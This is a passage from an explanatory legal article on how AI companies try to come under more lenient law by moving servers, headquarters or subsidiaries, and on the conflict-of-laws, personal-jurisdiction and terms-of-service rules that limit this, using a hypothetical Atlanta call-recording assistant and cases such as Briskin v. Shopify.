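# Jurisdictional arbitrage by AI companies and the conflict-of-laws rules that limit it

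## What moving a company or its computers can change in law

Jurisdictional arbitrage means arranging where a company or its systems legally operate so that a more lenient law applies to the same business. AI companies have plenty of room to try this because a service's users, computers and owner can all be in different places, and the company can freely choose the location of at least the computers and the owner.

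California generally forbids recording a phone call unless everyone on the line agrees (all-party consent). Georgia requires only one participant's agreement (one-party consent), and that participant can be the business itself. Suppose a company's AI system in Georgia answers a call from California and records it without the caller's knowledge. The company might argue that Georgia's rule frees it from needing the caller's consent. The Supreme Court of California considered nearly the same issue in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), which involved brokers in Atlanta instead of software, and mostly sided with California's rule. The court had to decide several separate questions, however, and a company that moves may win on one and lose on another.

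### What counts as arbitrage

Jurisdictional arbitrage is the part of regulatory arbitrage that depends on place. The law professor Elizabeth Pollman, in *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), defines regulatory arbitrage as "structuring activity to take advantage of gaps or differences in regulations or laws". The definition covers tax shelters, and also practices unrelated to place, such as Uber's treatment of its drivers as something other than employees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term only for firms that relocate to avoid stricter rules. That is a little too narrow here, since a company can stay where it is and move a server or rewrite a contract.

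Facebook did the latter. Pollman describes how its Irish office had managed the data of 1.5 billion users until the company changed its terms of service so that its US headquarters, under less strict privacy law, would handle that data instead. The users stayed where they were and kept the same service.

The motive is usually cost. In *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of the European Union's AI Act, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, while fines run up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A company therefore has reason to obey the letter of the law while spending as little as possible. The paper uses an existing word, "avoision", for conduct that keeps to the letter of a law, defeats its purpose, and is profitable. Jurisdictional arbitrage often fits that description, although a company can also move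 for ordinary reasons and come under a milder law by accident.

People often use the word "arbitrage" for three other things that companies do about laws they dislike.

Leaving a market is different from arbitrage, which means serving the same customers under another jurisdiction's rules. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), a European Commission spokesman replied that nothing in the act stopped Apple from introducing new products and that the decision was Apple's alone. In October the Austrian outlet Heute reported in *Apple-KI* (2026) that European users were still waiting. Whoever is right, Apple gave up the European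 business in this product, at least for now.

Lobbying for a weaker law differs from jurisdictional arbitrage, which leaves the law as it is and changes the company's position under it. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums) backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm a16z. The super PACs are spending heavily to get a national framework that would override state AI rules. The law professor Zephyr Teachout attacks the same campaign in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). If the campaign succeeds, the law will change for everybody, including companies that never moved anything.

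Lobbying and arbitrage feed each other. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats this warning as part of the industry's case against regulation. The possibility of moving can therefore help companies lobby even if none of them moves. Sometimes lobbying is a better plan than arbitrage. Pollman's example on the CLS Blue Sky Blog is the scooter company Bird, which could not have grown, or raised enough money, by launching only in cities with friendly laws. It launched more widely and pressed cities for new rules after it ran into trouble.

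Breaking a law where it applies is not arbitrage, as when a company secretly records Californians from an office in San Francisco. But a company that has moved may not know whether a law still applies to it until a court decides. Google, sued under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, argued that its conduct took place in the cloud and on remote servers, so the act should not apply. As Yew and colleagues recount, the judge refused to dismiss the case and pointed to photographs that Illinois residents had taken and uploaded through an Illinois internet address. The ruling only allowed the suit to continue, but it shows that a company relying on arbitrage risks having violated the stricter law from the first day, if that law turns out to have applied all along.

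### Three kinds of power over a company

Lawyers use the word "jurisdiction" for at least three different powers, which causes much of the confusion about these cases. *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter of a handbook for judges from the American Society of International Law, separates these powers as most American lawyers do.

Legislative jurisdiction (the handbook's "jurisdiction to prescribe") is a state's power to make its law apply to given people or conduct. The obvious basis is territory, since a state can regulate what happens inside its borders. Under international law, a country may also regulate conduct elsewhere that has "a substantial effect within its territory", in the words of the American Law Institute's current restatement, which a casebook on the open platform H2O reproduces. A country can also regulate its own companies abroad on the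 basis of their nationality. Effects matter most for AI services, because a computer in one place can easily affect a person in another. Applying a law to conduct outside the state that made it is called extraterritorial application, and between American states the US Constitution sets its outer limits.

Personal jurisdiction is a court's power over a particular defendant. American courts look for "minimum contacts" between the defendant and the state, enough to make the lawsuit fair. Courts in the place a company makes its home can hear claims about things it did anywhere in the world. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the US Supreme Court refused to let American courts use that power against a multinational that was not "essentially at home" in the state where it was sued, over wrongs that a foreign subsidiary had allegedly committed entirely overseas. Moving a headquarters can therefore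 take some lawsuits away from a state's courts, but it has much less effect on lawsuits over the company's own dealings with that state's residents.

Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel obedience by seizing property, collecting fines or making arrests, and it normally stops at the border. Suppose a company sells an AI call-answering service to Americans and keeps all its money in a bank abroad. An American court may well have power over the company, and American law may well govern what it did to its American callers. In that case the court can order it to pay. Even then, according to the American Society of International Law handbook, the United States may not seize property in another country to satisfy the judgment. The winner has to ask the courts of the country where the money is to enforce it. Oliver Wendell Holmes recognized the same limit in a 1911 opinion, writing that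 a state may punish a person who causes harm there from outside "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power".

The effect of a move depends on what the company moves. Moving the servers changes where the computing happens and lets the company argue that the regulated conduct happened there too. It doesn't change where the caller is, so it has no legal benefit if the law depends on the caller's location. Moving the headquarters affects where people can sue the company over conduct elsewhere. Moving its money affects whether a winning plaintiff or a regulator can collect. That can matter more in practice than the other two moves, but only for a company willing to keep few assets where its customers are.

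### Why a court applies another state's law

Most lawsuits involve only one place, as when two neighbors in Fresno dispute a fence and a court there applies California law. When the facts span several states or countries, a court has to decide whose law applies, and the rules for deciding this are called conflict of laws, or choice of law. The state or country whose court hears the case is called the forum.

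Courts sometimes apply another state's law instead of their own. *Reich v. Purcell*, a 1967 California decision that the Supreme Court of California recounts in *Kearney*, is an example. Mrs. Reich, who lived in Ohio, was driving through Missouri with her two children when her car and that of Purcell, a Californian, collided. She and one of the children died. Her husband and the surviving child later moved to California and sued Purcell there for wrongful death. Missouri capped damages in such cases at $25,000, while Ohio and California had no cap. The California court applied Ohio law. It reasoned that Missouri's cap existed mainly to protect local defendants, and nobody in the case came from Missouri. The family's later move to California gave that state no stake in how much they recovered, because they had not lived there when the accident happened.

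If courts always applied their own law, a plaintiff could choose the law by choosing the court, and people who had obeyed the law at home could be liable under the law of a state they had no reason to think about. Applying another state's law in the right cases guards against both problems. It also respects the other state's purpose in making its law, which may be directly at stake.

A court gets its authority from the state that created it, so that state's rules determine when the court applies another state's law. No common code of choice-of-law rules binds all the American states. The Constitution rules out some choices but leaves the states wide room to differ.

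A court's choice-of-law rule can make a large difference to damages. Before *Reich*, California followed the law of the place of the wrong, so the trial judge applied Missouri's $25,000 limit. The higher court changed the rule, which removed the limit even though the facts of the crash were the same. A Georgia judge hearing the recorded-call case would start from Georgia's choice-of-law rules, not California's. This is one reason lawyers fight so hard over where a case is heard.

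### Private lawsuits and public enforcement

The last few paragraphs are about private lawsuits, in which one person or company sues another. In these cases, the court may be able to choose between two states' laws. If it chooses the other state's law, it continues the case under that law, as when a California court applied Ohio law and the Reich family got uncapped damages.

A regulator is in a different position because it enforces only its own statute. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and on September 28, 2026 asked a court for a temporary injunction. Scribner (2026) reports in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* that the state wants to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. If Florida wins the injunction, OpenAI might have to change ChatGPT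 there or withdraw some services. No one in that case will ask the judge to apply California's consumer law because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. Courts do not, as a rule, enforce another state's penal, tax or regulatory laws, and Uthmeier has no authority to sue under them anyway.

How far the regulator's statute reaches in such a case depends on whether the legislature wrote it to cover the conduct and whether the Constitution (or, between countries, international law) allows that. Florida's demand to keep its minors off a chatbot concerns people in Florida, but its demand for an order on how OpenAI develops models concerns work the company does largely elsewhere, which is harder for one state to control.

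Some legislatures settle the first part in the text of the law. The EU's AI Act applies to providers and deployers in other countries when people use the system's output in the Union. Yew and colleagues point out that the drafters said they wanted this clause to prevent circumvention. Other laws leave gaps, which can have large consequences. *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage* (Riles, 2016) opens with the American insurer AIG, whose London traders brought the parent company close to failure in 2008. American insurance and finance regulators could do little about that trading, which exposed American taxpayers to a bill of $182 billion. Riles treats regulatory arbitrage as a problem for conflict of laws, an ambitious idea because regulators do not normally choose among laws.

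The same statute can come up in both a prosecution and a private suit. California's recording rule is part of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), which is in the state's Penal Code, so a prosecutor can enforce it. A separate section lets the person on the other end of the line sue. In a prosecution, the judge would have to decide whether the act covers a call that someone recorded in Georgia. In a private suit, the judge would have to decide that and, if Georgia's law also covers the call, which state's law should give way.

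A presence in Georgia can help a company defend against a private lawsuit even when California's statute plainly covers the call, because it brings Georgia's competing law into the case. Georgia's law doesn't help against a California prosecutor, so the company has to show that the statute does not cover the call or that the Constitution forbids the state to apply it.

### The order of the steps

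A judge or lawyer can determine whether a move has succeeded by answering the questions below in order. The third and fifth mostly do not apply to a case brought by a regulator, since a regulator never signed the company's terms of service and has only one law to enforce.

1. List the places that the company, its computers and its users touch.
2. Find a court with personal jurisdiction over the company.
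3. Check what the terms of service can change about the court or the law.
4. Decide where the conduct, such as the recording, took place.
5. Resolve any clash between two states' laws.
6. Check the constitutional limits on the state's reach.
7. If the case crosses a national border, apply the other country's rules on reach.
8. Enforce the order, judgment or fine where the company has people or property.

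## Listing the places an AI service touches, and how companies move them

Suppose a company with offices in Atlanta and servers in Virginia sells restaurants an AI assistant that answers their phones and web chats. It records 10,000 conversations a month, including 1,500 with people in California and 800 with people in Pennsylvania. Nobody tells these people about the recording. Georgia and Virginia require only one party to consent to recording, while California and Pennsylvania generally require all parties to consent. This arrangement is ordinary, and the company would presumably want Georgia's rule to cover all 10,000 conversations.

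A lawyer who wants to know whether it does starts by listing every place the service touches.

| Connection | What it means | How easily the company can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | The state or country that registered the company | Easily, by paperwork |
| Headquarters | Where managers run the business | At some cost, since staff must move or leave |
| Training | The data center where a developer builds the model | Fairly easily with rented computers |
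| Model weights | The file of numbers that makes up the trained model | Very easily, by copying |
| Servers | The computers that run the model for users | Easily, if rented |
| Business customer | The company that buys the service | Only by giving up the customer |
| End user | The person who talks or types to the system | Only by giving up the user |
| Person affected | Anyone whose voice, image or interests are at stake | Not at all |
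| Place of use | Where somebody acts on the system's output | Rarely, since customers decide this |

Several of these places are easy to confuse. Someone in San Diego can book a table in Atlanta, so the restaurant's address doesn't show which state's recording law might protect the caller. The recording may also affect someone other than the caller, such as a friend on speakerphone. If the Atlanta company licensed its model, someone else chose where to train it.

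The easy moves are mostly at the top of the table. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) explains why digital services are especially mobile. A carmaker that moves its factory abroad still has to get its cars past customs, where the government can seize them. A digital service crosses the border over the internet, and serving one more customer from far away costs very little. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a tax on data centers gives companies a reason to compute elsewhere, while consumption is harder to relocate. Other laws that depend on where the user is should also be harder to avoid by moving.

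### How companies relocate

The clearest case of relocated AI training is a response to American restrictions on selling advanced Nvidia chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained their latest models in south-east Asian data centers, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). TechSpot explains that the rules did not stop a non-Chinese operator in a permitted country from buying the chips and renting out time on them. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center company GDS Holdings, told Asia Times that the controls restrict shipments of chips but not the movement of data or trained models. A company can therefore train a model abroad and bring the weights home to serve its Chinese users.

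Copyright gives companies a different reason to choose where they copy. Google scanned the books for its Google Books service in the United States, where it could rely on fair use, a defense that permits some copying without a license. Europeans could still search the scanned books, but the copying had happened outside the reach of European copyright law. Lancieri and colleagues see the same incentive for AI training, though they give no example of a developer that moved its training for this reason. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but whether that law covers training outside the Union is unsettled. The place of training was also an issue in the English case *Getty Images v. Stability AI*.

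Companies have a longer history of using remote servers to argue that a law does not reach them. When the FBI demanded emails that Microsoft stored in European data centers, a federal appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand them over. Google also pointed to its remote servers when it was sued under the Illinois biometric privacy law, but the court refused to dismiss the case. There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI company moving servers from one American state to another to escape a state's law, perhaps only because companies seldom announce such reasons.

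A company can also set up a subsidiary in a place with a friendlier regulator. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company with a main establishment in one member country deals mostly with that country's privacy authority. In 2023 OpenAI had no such establishment, so regulators in several countries could pursue it separately, and Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT for most of April. Fortune's *OpenAI realizes that engaging with Europe, rather than threatening it* (2023) noted the advantage of settling in one country and described Ireland's authority as generally friendly to large technology companies. OpenAI then made an Irish company responsible for its European users' data from February 15, 2024. Other national authorities would then have to refer their concerns to Ireland, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. CPO Magazine reported that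 most of the data would still go to San Francisco for processing. OpenAI still had to follow the GDPR, so changing its regulator was a milder kind of arbitrage than escaping the law.

The Chinese-founded start-up Manus relocated its entire business. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched an AI agent in March 2025. After a $75 million investment round led by the American firm Benchmark, it closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and re-registered in Singapore, which took it outside American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought it in December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

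China then ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds. *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Meta had barred Manus staff from its internal data systems. In August, Manus announced that it would become independent again. The move to Singapore worked against one country's rules but not China's, because Chinese engineers had built the product in China before Manus changed its registration and offices.

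The last method is for a company to put another company between itself and the user. The south-east Asian data centers do this for Chinese developers, who never have to import a chip. Microsoft used a different version in Europe, where it argued that schools using its software were the "controllers" of their students' data, meaning the party with the main legal duties, and so had to answer the students' questions. That argument was about roles and had little to do with place. There seems to be no documented case of an AI company choosing a vendor in a lenient state to avoid a stricter state's law. But ordinary outsourcing can produce the same result by accident. For example, a Los Angeles restaurant that hires the Atlanta company puts a recorder under Georgia law between itself and its Californian callers.

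### Ways around the EU AI Act

Most ways of escaping a law don't involve moving. Yew and colleagues searched the AI Act for opportunities for avoision and sorted the tactics they found into three groups.

Geography matters mainly for tactics that take a system outside the act's scope altogether. For example, a company could run its models outside the EU and send the output to an employee, also outside the EU, who then makes a decision about someone in France. The act's clause on output used in the EU is meant to stop such tactics, but the company could argue that only the employee's decision, and not the AI system's output, had reached the EU.

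Others rely on the act's exemptions. A company might label commercial work as scientific research, or release a model as open source while holding back what others would need to use it.

In the remaining group, companies accept that the act applies and aim for a category with fewer duties. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer might keep just below that threshold, or use a larger model to train a smaller one. Companies may also try to avoid being the "provider", the party that puts a system on the market under its own name and has most of the duties. The act defines a "deployer" as an organization that uses a system under its own authority, whereas the usual sense also covers companies that offer AI to others. If the Atlanta company sold its assistant to restaurants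 in Paris, it would probably be the provider and the restaurants the deployers.

Yew and colleagues call these behaviors hypotheses. They found little documented avoidance of the act, partly because it is new, and no court had interpreted it when they wrote. Some of the tricks may fail the first time companies try them.

### Whether companies really relocate

There is little evidence that companies move to escape regulation. Lancieri and colleagues call it "a relatively rare scenario" even for digital products, though this is their judgment rather than a count. Cryptocurrency is a plausible exception. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines initial coin offerings, in which companies raised money by selling digital tokens online, after the American securities regulator took a harder line in July 2017. Token sales were cheap to move, and nothing comparable changed across Europe at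 the time, so a shift there would point to the American action, although other explanations also need checking, according to the study. An AI company with thousands of employees and its own data centers is much harder to move than a token sale.

Surveys mostly record intentions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites one by Tech Nation, a British network for technology start-ups, in which 43% of founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters out of the United Kingdom. The submission that reported the survey also listed scarce capital and talent as problems, so regulation may have had little influence on the answers. Companies also threaten to leave and then stay. Reuters reported in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if the rules there were too strict, and by September the company was hiring for an office in Dublin.

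A company that dislikes a law can also drop the product. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reviews academic papers, journalism and industry reports on why organizations never build AI systems or abandon them. Legal and regulatory concerns were one of six groups of reasons, alongside reasons such as cost and poor data. Counting only relocations misses these decisions.

OpenAI's well-known warning about "regulatory arbitrage" was about uneven enforcement of state AI laws, though it is often taken to be about companies moving. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote to the White House's science office in March 2025 that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states", because state AI laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones and so would burden only the American companies. *Mutually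 Assured Deregulation* paraphrases the letter as if it predicted that American companies would leave, which it doesn't. OpenAI came closer to that prediction a few weeks later, when it told the British government that AI investment would flow to places whose rules encouraged development.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that regulation slows companies down much less than they claim. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot Ernie for about six months while officials assessed it. The article also cites law professor Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, and restrictive immigration and labor laws. Well-designed oversight can even speed companies up. A British scheme that lets financial companies test products under supervision cut the time to authorization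 by 40%. The article concedes that bad rules are expensive, and cites estimates that the American banking reforms of 2010 added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

This is a good answer to the claim that rules drive developers away, but it mostly doesn't address Lehane's point about enforcement. A state would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no property in America. It could still act against an American business that builds a product on the Chinese model, but that would only partly solve the problem.

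### How governments respond

Lancieri and colleagues describe the contest between governments and companies as a game with three steps. First, a government decides whether to regulate, and usually covers only conduct on its own territory, where enforcement is easiest. Next, companies comply, leave the market or evade the rule through jurisdictional arbitrage. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct elsewhere, and the game may start again.

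It can end with no regulation, with products that comply, with some companies complying while others get away with evasion, or with companies leaving. Few companies bother with evasion, partly because they know that the third step may come.

Real cases fit the model fairly well. After Microsoft won its case about the emails, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which ended the advantage of a foreign server by making American companies hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it. The American government has so far left the gap for rented chips open. It wrote a rule that would have treated leasing restricted chips abroad to Chinese customers as an export violation, but withdrew it in 2025 before it took full effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, finds solid evidence that Chinese companies use the gap and says Washington has taken few steps to close it. The AI Act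 skipped a step in the model, since its drafters extended it to foreign companies before anyone had tried to evade it.

Governments have reasons not to extend every law abroad. If they did, companies would face overlapping and sometimes contradictory duties, and might have to build a separate product for each country, at a higher price or lower quality. Some governments also gain from being lenient. Lancieri and colleagues point to Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore part of the burden. They expect fragmented national rules for AI, with occasional cooperation between friendly countries.

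The model fits American states less well. A state cannot extend its laws as freely as a country can, because the Constitution limits a state's power over business outside its borders and states have no customs officers.

Complying is probably the cheapest choice for the Atlanta company. It could play a short notice of recording at the start of every call and show one in every chat. It could also change the service only for people in certain states, as xAI did with its chatbot Grok in Minnesota, but a California area code doesn't prove that the caller is in California. If it does neither, it runs the risk that Georgia's law won't govern 2,300 conversations every month.

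## Checking which court can hear the case and what the terms of service can change

Georgia's law is more likely to govern those 2,300 conversations if the lawsuits about them are heard in Georgia, where a judge would start from Georgia's choice-of-law rules. The company can try to keep cases there by arguing that courts in other states have no power over it. It can also write terms of service in which users agree to sue in a particular place, have a particular law apply, or resolve disputes outside court.

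### General and specific jurisdiction

American courts have two kinds of personal jurisdiction. General jurisdiction lets courts in a company's home states, normally the state that incorporated it and the state of its headquarters, hear any claim against it. Specific jurisdiction lets a state's courts hear only claims connected with the company's dealings in or with that state. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Where Can Privacy Plaintiffs Sue When Injury Is Online?* points out that a website owner based elsewhere faces privacy suits in California or Pennsylvania only if the court has specific jurisdiction.

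The Atlanta company is at home in Georgia, and in its state of incorporation if that is different. Renting servers in Virginia doesn't make it at home there. Anyone in the country could therefore sue it in Georgia over any of the 10,000 conversations, but a Californian who wants to sue in California needs specific jurisdiction.

Federal courts in California apply a three-part test. The company must have purposefully directed its activities at the state or chosen to do business there, the claim must "arise out of or relate to" those activities, and hearing the case must be reasonable. The plaintiff must show the first two parts. The company must then make a compelling case that a suit there would be unreasonable.

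For wrongs such as invasion of privacy, the first part usually depends on *Calder v. Jones*, a 1984 Supreme Court case. The court let the actress Shirley Jones, who lived and worked in California, sue journalists from Florida in California over an allegedly libelous story they had written about her for the National Enquirer. Lower courts drew an "effects test" from the case, which requires that the defendant committed an intentional act, expressly aimed it at the state, and knew that the harm would occur there. Online companies mostly contest the express aiming requirement, since many of them treat users in every state alike.

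### Briskin v. Shopify

The leading case on this point is *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In June 2019 Brandon Briskin, a Californian, used his iPhone to buy athletic wear from a California retailer. When he pressed "Pay now", his name, address and card details went to Shopify, a Canadian company that runs online shops and checkouts for merchants. Nothing on the screen mentioned Shopify. Briskin alleged that Shopify also put cookies (small tracking files) on his phone, followed his shopping across its network of merchants, and sold the resulting profile. He sued under several California laws, including CIPA.

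Shopify argued that Briskin could sue only in New York, Delaware or Canada, where its companies were incorporated or based. A trial judge and three appeal judges agreed that California's courts had no jurisdiction over the company. The Ninth Circuit then reheard the case with eleven judges, and ten of them decided that Briskin could sue in California.

Neither side disputed that Shopify had acted intentionally or that it knew where any harm would occur, so the remaining question was whether it had expressly aimed its conduct at California. Shopify argued that it didn't care where shoppers were and that only 8% of its merchants were in California. The full court overruled an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, about a pornography site run from Poland, that had required a website to focus specially on the place where the plaintiff sued. The judges reasoned that this requirement would let a company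 direct its business at all fifty states and escape specific jurisdiction in every one. They held that an interactive platform expressly aims at a state when its contacts there are its "own choice" and not random or isolated, even if it serves the whole country.

The court relied particularly on Shopify's concession that its technology let it know the phone was in California when it installed the cookies, and on the allegation that it sold the profiles it built from the data. The court compared Shopify to someone who enters a Californian's home by deception and takes information from the files. Shopify objected that it might face suits in all fifty states. The court replied that this might be true but was not unfair if Shopify's contacts with the other states were like those with California.

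Shopify's best precedent was *Walden v. Fiore*, in which the Supreme Court said in 2014 that a plaintiff "cannot be the only link" between a defendant and a state. The court did not let two Nevada residents sue an officer in Nevada for seizing their cash while they were traveling through Atlanta. The Ninth Circuit distinguished the case because the officer had done nothing in Nevada and sent nothing there, while Shopify had put software on a phone in California. The Supreme Court had also expressly left open how the rule applies to online conduct.

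Judge Consuelo Callahan, the one dissenter, thought that Shopify had formed a relationship with Briskin but not with California, since it would have installed the same cookie wherever he was. She imagined him shopping on his phone while driving from California into Nevada and on to Oregon, with Shopify adding to his profile at each stop. All three states would probably have jurisdiction under the new rule. To stay out of a state's courts, companies would have to "expressly avoid" the state, for example by geoblocking. She feared this requirement could chill business on the internet.

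The majority answered that Shopify allegedly knew where the phone was. That distinguishes Briskin's case from cases where a company doesn't know a user's location, but it doesn't really answer the Lake Tahoe example, because the same software could detect each new location as he drove.

The judges also differed on whether the location of computers matters. Callahan noted that nobody had established whether Shopify's servers were in California, and that other courts have often treated server location as relevant. The majority ruled without knowing where the servers were. Judge Daniel Collins agreed with the result but thought the case was even simpler, because the software had done its work on a phone in California and so Shopify had acted there. He called such wrongs "automated torts" and attributed them to whoever deliberately sent the software into the state. In his view, it doesn't matter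 where an AI company's engineers built the system. But he added that states can choose narrower rules for their own courts. In 1997, for example, a federal appeals court read one New York provision as covering only wrongs the defendant committed while physically in New York.

So far, Briskin has won only the right to sue Shopify in California. In January 2026, after Shopify had spent more than four years defending the case, the trial judge dismissed his claims because he had described Shopify's practices in 2021 and had no evidence that they were the same in 2019, when he bought the clothes. The judge left room for an amended complaint. Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?* whether California still has jurisdiction if Shopify never broke California law. It usually does, because a court must have power over a defendant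 before it can decide whether the accusations are true. Goldman's stronger complaint is that he can't tell his students how Shopify could avoid California's courts.

### Whether other courts agree

Two months after *Briskin*, the Ninth Circuit applied its ruling to the pizza chain Papa Johns in *Thomas v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (2025). A customer had sued over "session replay code", which records a visitor's clicks, scrolling and typing on a website. A three-judge panel held that California's courts had jurisdiction because the chain's national website appealed to Californians and profited from them. The customer still lost, because a party to a conversation cannot eavesdrop on it under the CIPA section she relied on, and she hadn't alleged that Papa Johns helped anyone else to listen.

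Two days later the same Ninth Circuit judges decided *Mikulsky v. Bloomingdale's, LLC* (2025) and again found jurisdiction. This complaint did allege that the retailer had helped outside suppliers of the code read visitors' messages, so the wiretapping claim survived. Both decisions are short and set no precedent. The judges did not discuss in either one whether the retailer knew a visitor's location before the code started to run.

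That question decided a Pennsylvania case about the same pizza chain and the same kind of code. In *Hasson v. FullStory, Inc* (2024), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighboring states, ruled that Jordan Schnur, a Pennsylvanian who had visited the Papa Johns site to order food, could not sue the company in Pennsylvania. Papa Johns had about 85 restaurants in the state, but its website was aimed at the whole country. Schnur had not alleged that the company knew he was in Pennsylvania before it sent the code to his browser, and finding out afterwards was not enough.

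The court also considered the ordinary test, under which a claim must relate to the company's business in the state. In what it called a "close call," it decided that selling pizza in Pennsylvania had too little to do with recording people on a website. Judge Peter Phipps dissented on this point. The First Circuit, based in Boston, had reached a similar result in a Massachusetts customer's suit against Bloomingdale's. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) described that suit as almost identical to Mikulsky's and noted in August 2025 that no appeals court outside the Ninth Circuit had formally adopted *Briskin*.

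The two circuits disagree, but a little less than the results suggest. Shopify conceded that it could tell where Briskin's phone was, and the Third Circuit requires plaintiffs to allege at least that kind of knowledge, though it doesn't treat it as enough by itself. But the Third Circuit also drew on the Polish pornography case, which the Ninth Circuit overruled about seven months later. In *If You're Everywhere, Can You Be Sued Anywhere?* (2026), the law firm Freshfields calls this an apparent split and thinks the Supreme Court may plausibly take up the question.

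Federal courts also refuse cases in which the plaintiff suffered no concrete injury, but the company may still face the claim in state court. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Not Every Wiretap Claim Belongs in Federal Court* (2026) describes a Pennsylvania woman's suit under WESCA, the state's all-party consent law. The defendants won in the federal trial court, but the plaintiff then conceded that she had no injury of the kind federal courts require, so the Third Circuit threw out the judgment and sent the case back to state court.

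### Where people could sue the Atlanta company

California's courts could probably hear a case about the 1,500 Californian conversations. The company records them as part of its regular business, they make up 15% of its traffic, and it may see a caller's number or a chat user's approximate location before recording begins. Its best argument against jurisdiction would be that the callers chose to contact a restaurant, which chose the software. That argument would have some force if all its restaurants were in Georgia and the calls came from Californians planning trips, but very little if the company had sold the assistant to restaurants in Los Angeles.

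A California court would not gain power over the Pennsylvanians' claims in this way, because their conversations have no connection with California. Pennsylvanians who wanted to sue at home would face the less favorable rule in *Hasson*. That case involved a similar company, FullStory, a Georgia software business that supplied the session replay code and had no offices or employees in Pennsylvania. The Third Circuit found that FullStory had not expressly aimed its conduct at the state, but sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether the claim related to its work for other Pennsylvania clients. If the company here had no restaurant customers in Pennsylvania, federal courts in that state might therefore be unable to hear claims over the 800 Pennsylvanian conversations. Pennsylvania's own courts would not have to follow the Third Circuit's reading of the Constitution.

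If the company won that argument, the Pennsylvanians could still sue in Georgia, which is where the company would like the case to be.

### Three clauses in the terms of service

Terms of service often contain a governing-law clause, which names the law that governs the contract, and a forum clause, which names the courts. Many also have an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker, with a class waiver that stops users from suing as a group. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users of ChatGPT, have all of these.

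OpenAI's governing-law clause reads: "California law will govern these Terms except for its conflicts of laws principles." The exception keeps a judge from using California's choice-of-law rules to apply another state's law. OpenAI chose the law of its home state, which is stricter on privacy than most, so this is not arbitrage. The clause mainly saves the company from having its contract interpreted under fifty states' laws. The forum clause requires any claim that reaches a court to be heard "exclusively" in San Francisco. A user in Maine would have to sue there even if Maine courts had personal jurisdiction over OpenAI, because the user has already agreed to the clause.

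The arbitration clause can do much more, because users and the company agree to "final and binding arbitration" of individual claims only, without a jury. A user can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and can still go to small claims court. Hearings take place by video or in person, usually in the user's home county. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar claims, the arbitration provider handles them in batches of up to 50.

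A lawsuit from May 2026 shows why arbitration clauses and class waivers matter. The plaintiff accuses OpenAI of letting third parties collect what people typed into ChatGPT, and seeks to represent a class in the millions. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) allows damages of $5,000 per violation. Damages for a class of that size could threaten even a large company, but few people would hire a lawyer to arbitrate a $5,000 claim. The US Supreme Court ruled in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that federal arbitration law overrides a California rule against many class waivers in consumer arbitration agreements, so a state can't easily protect its residents from them.

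The clauses work only if the user agreed to them. *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, explains that California's courts look for notice of the terms and some act of acceptance. Ticking a box marked "I agree" usually satisfies both, but using a site with a link to its terms at the bottom of the page usually doesn't. ChatGPT's home page had a line saying that anyone who sends a message agrees to the terms, but a user could type and send without looking at it. The firm thinks this may not be enough, in which case the class action could go ahead in court.

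### When a court ignores the chosen law

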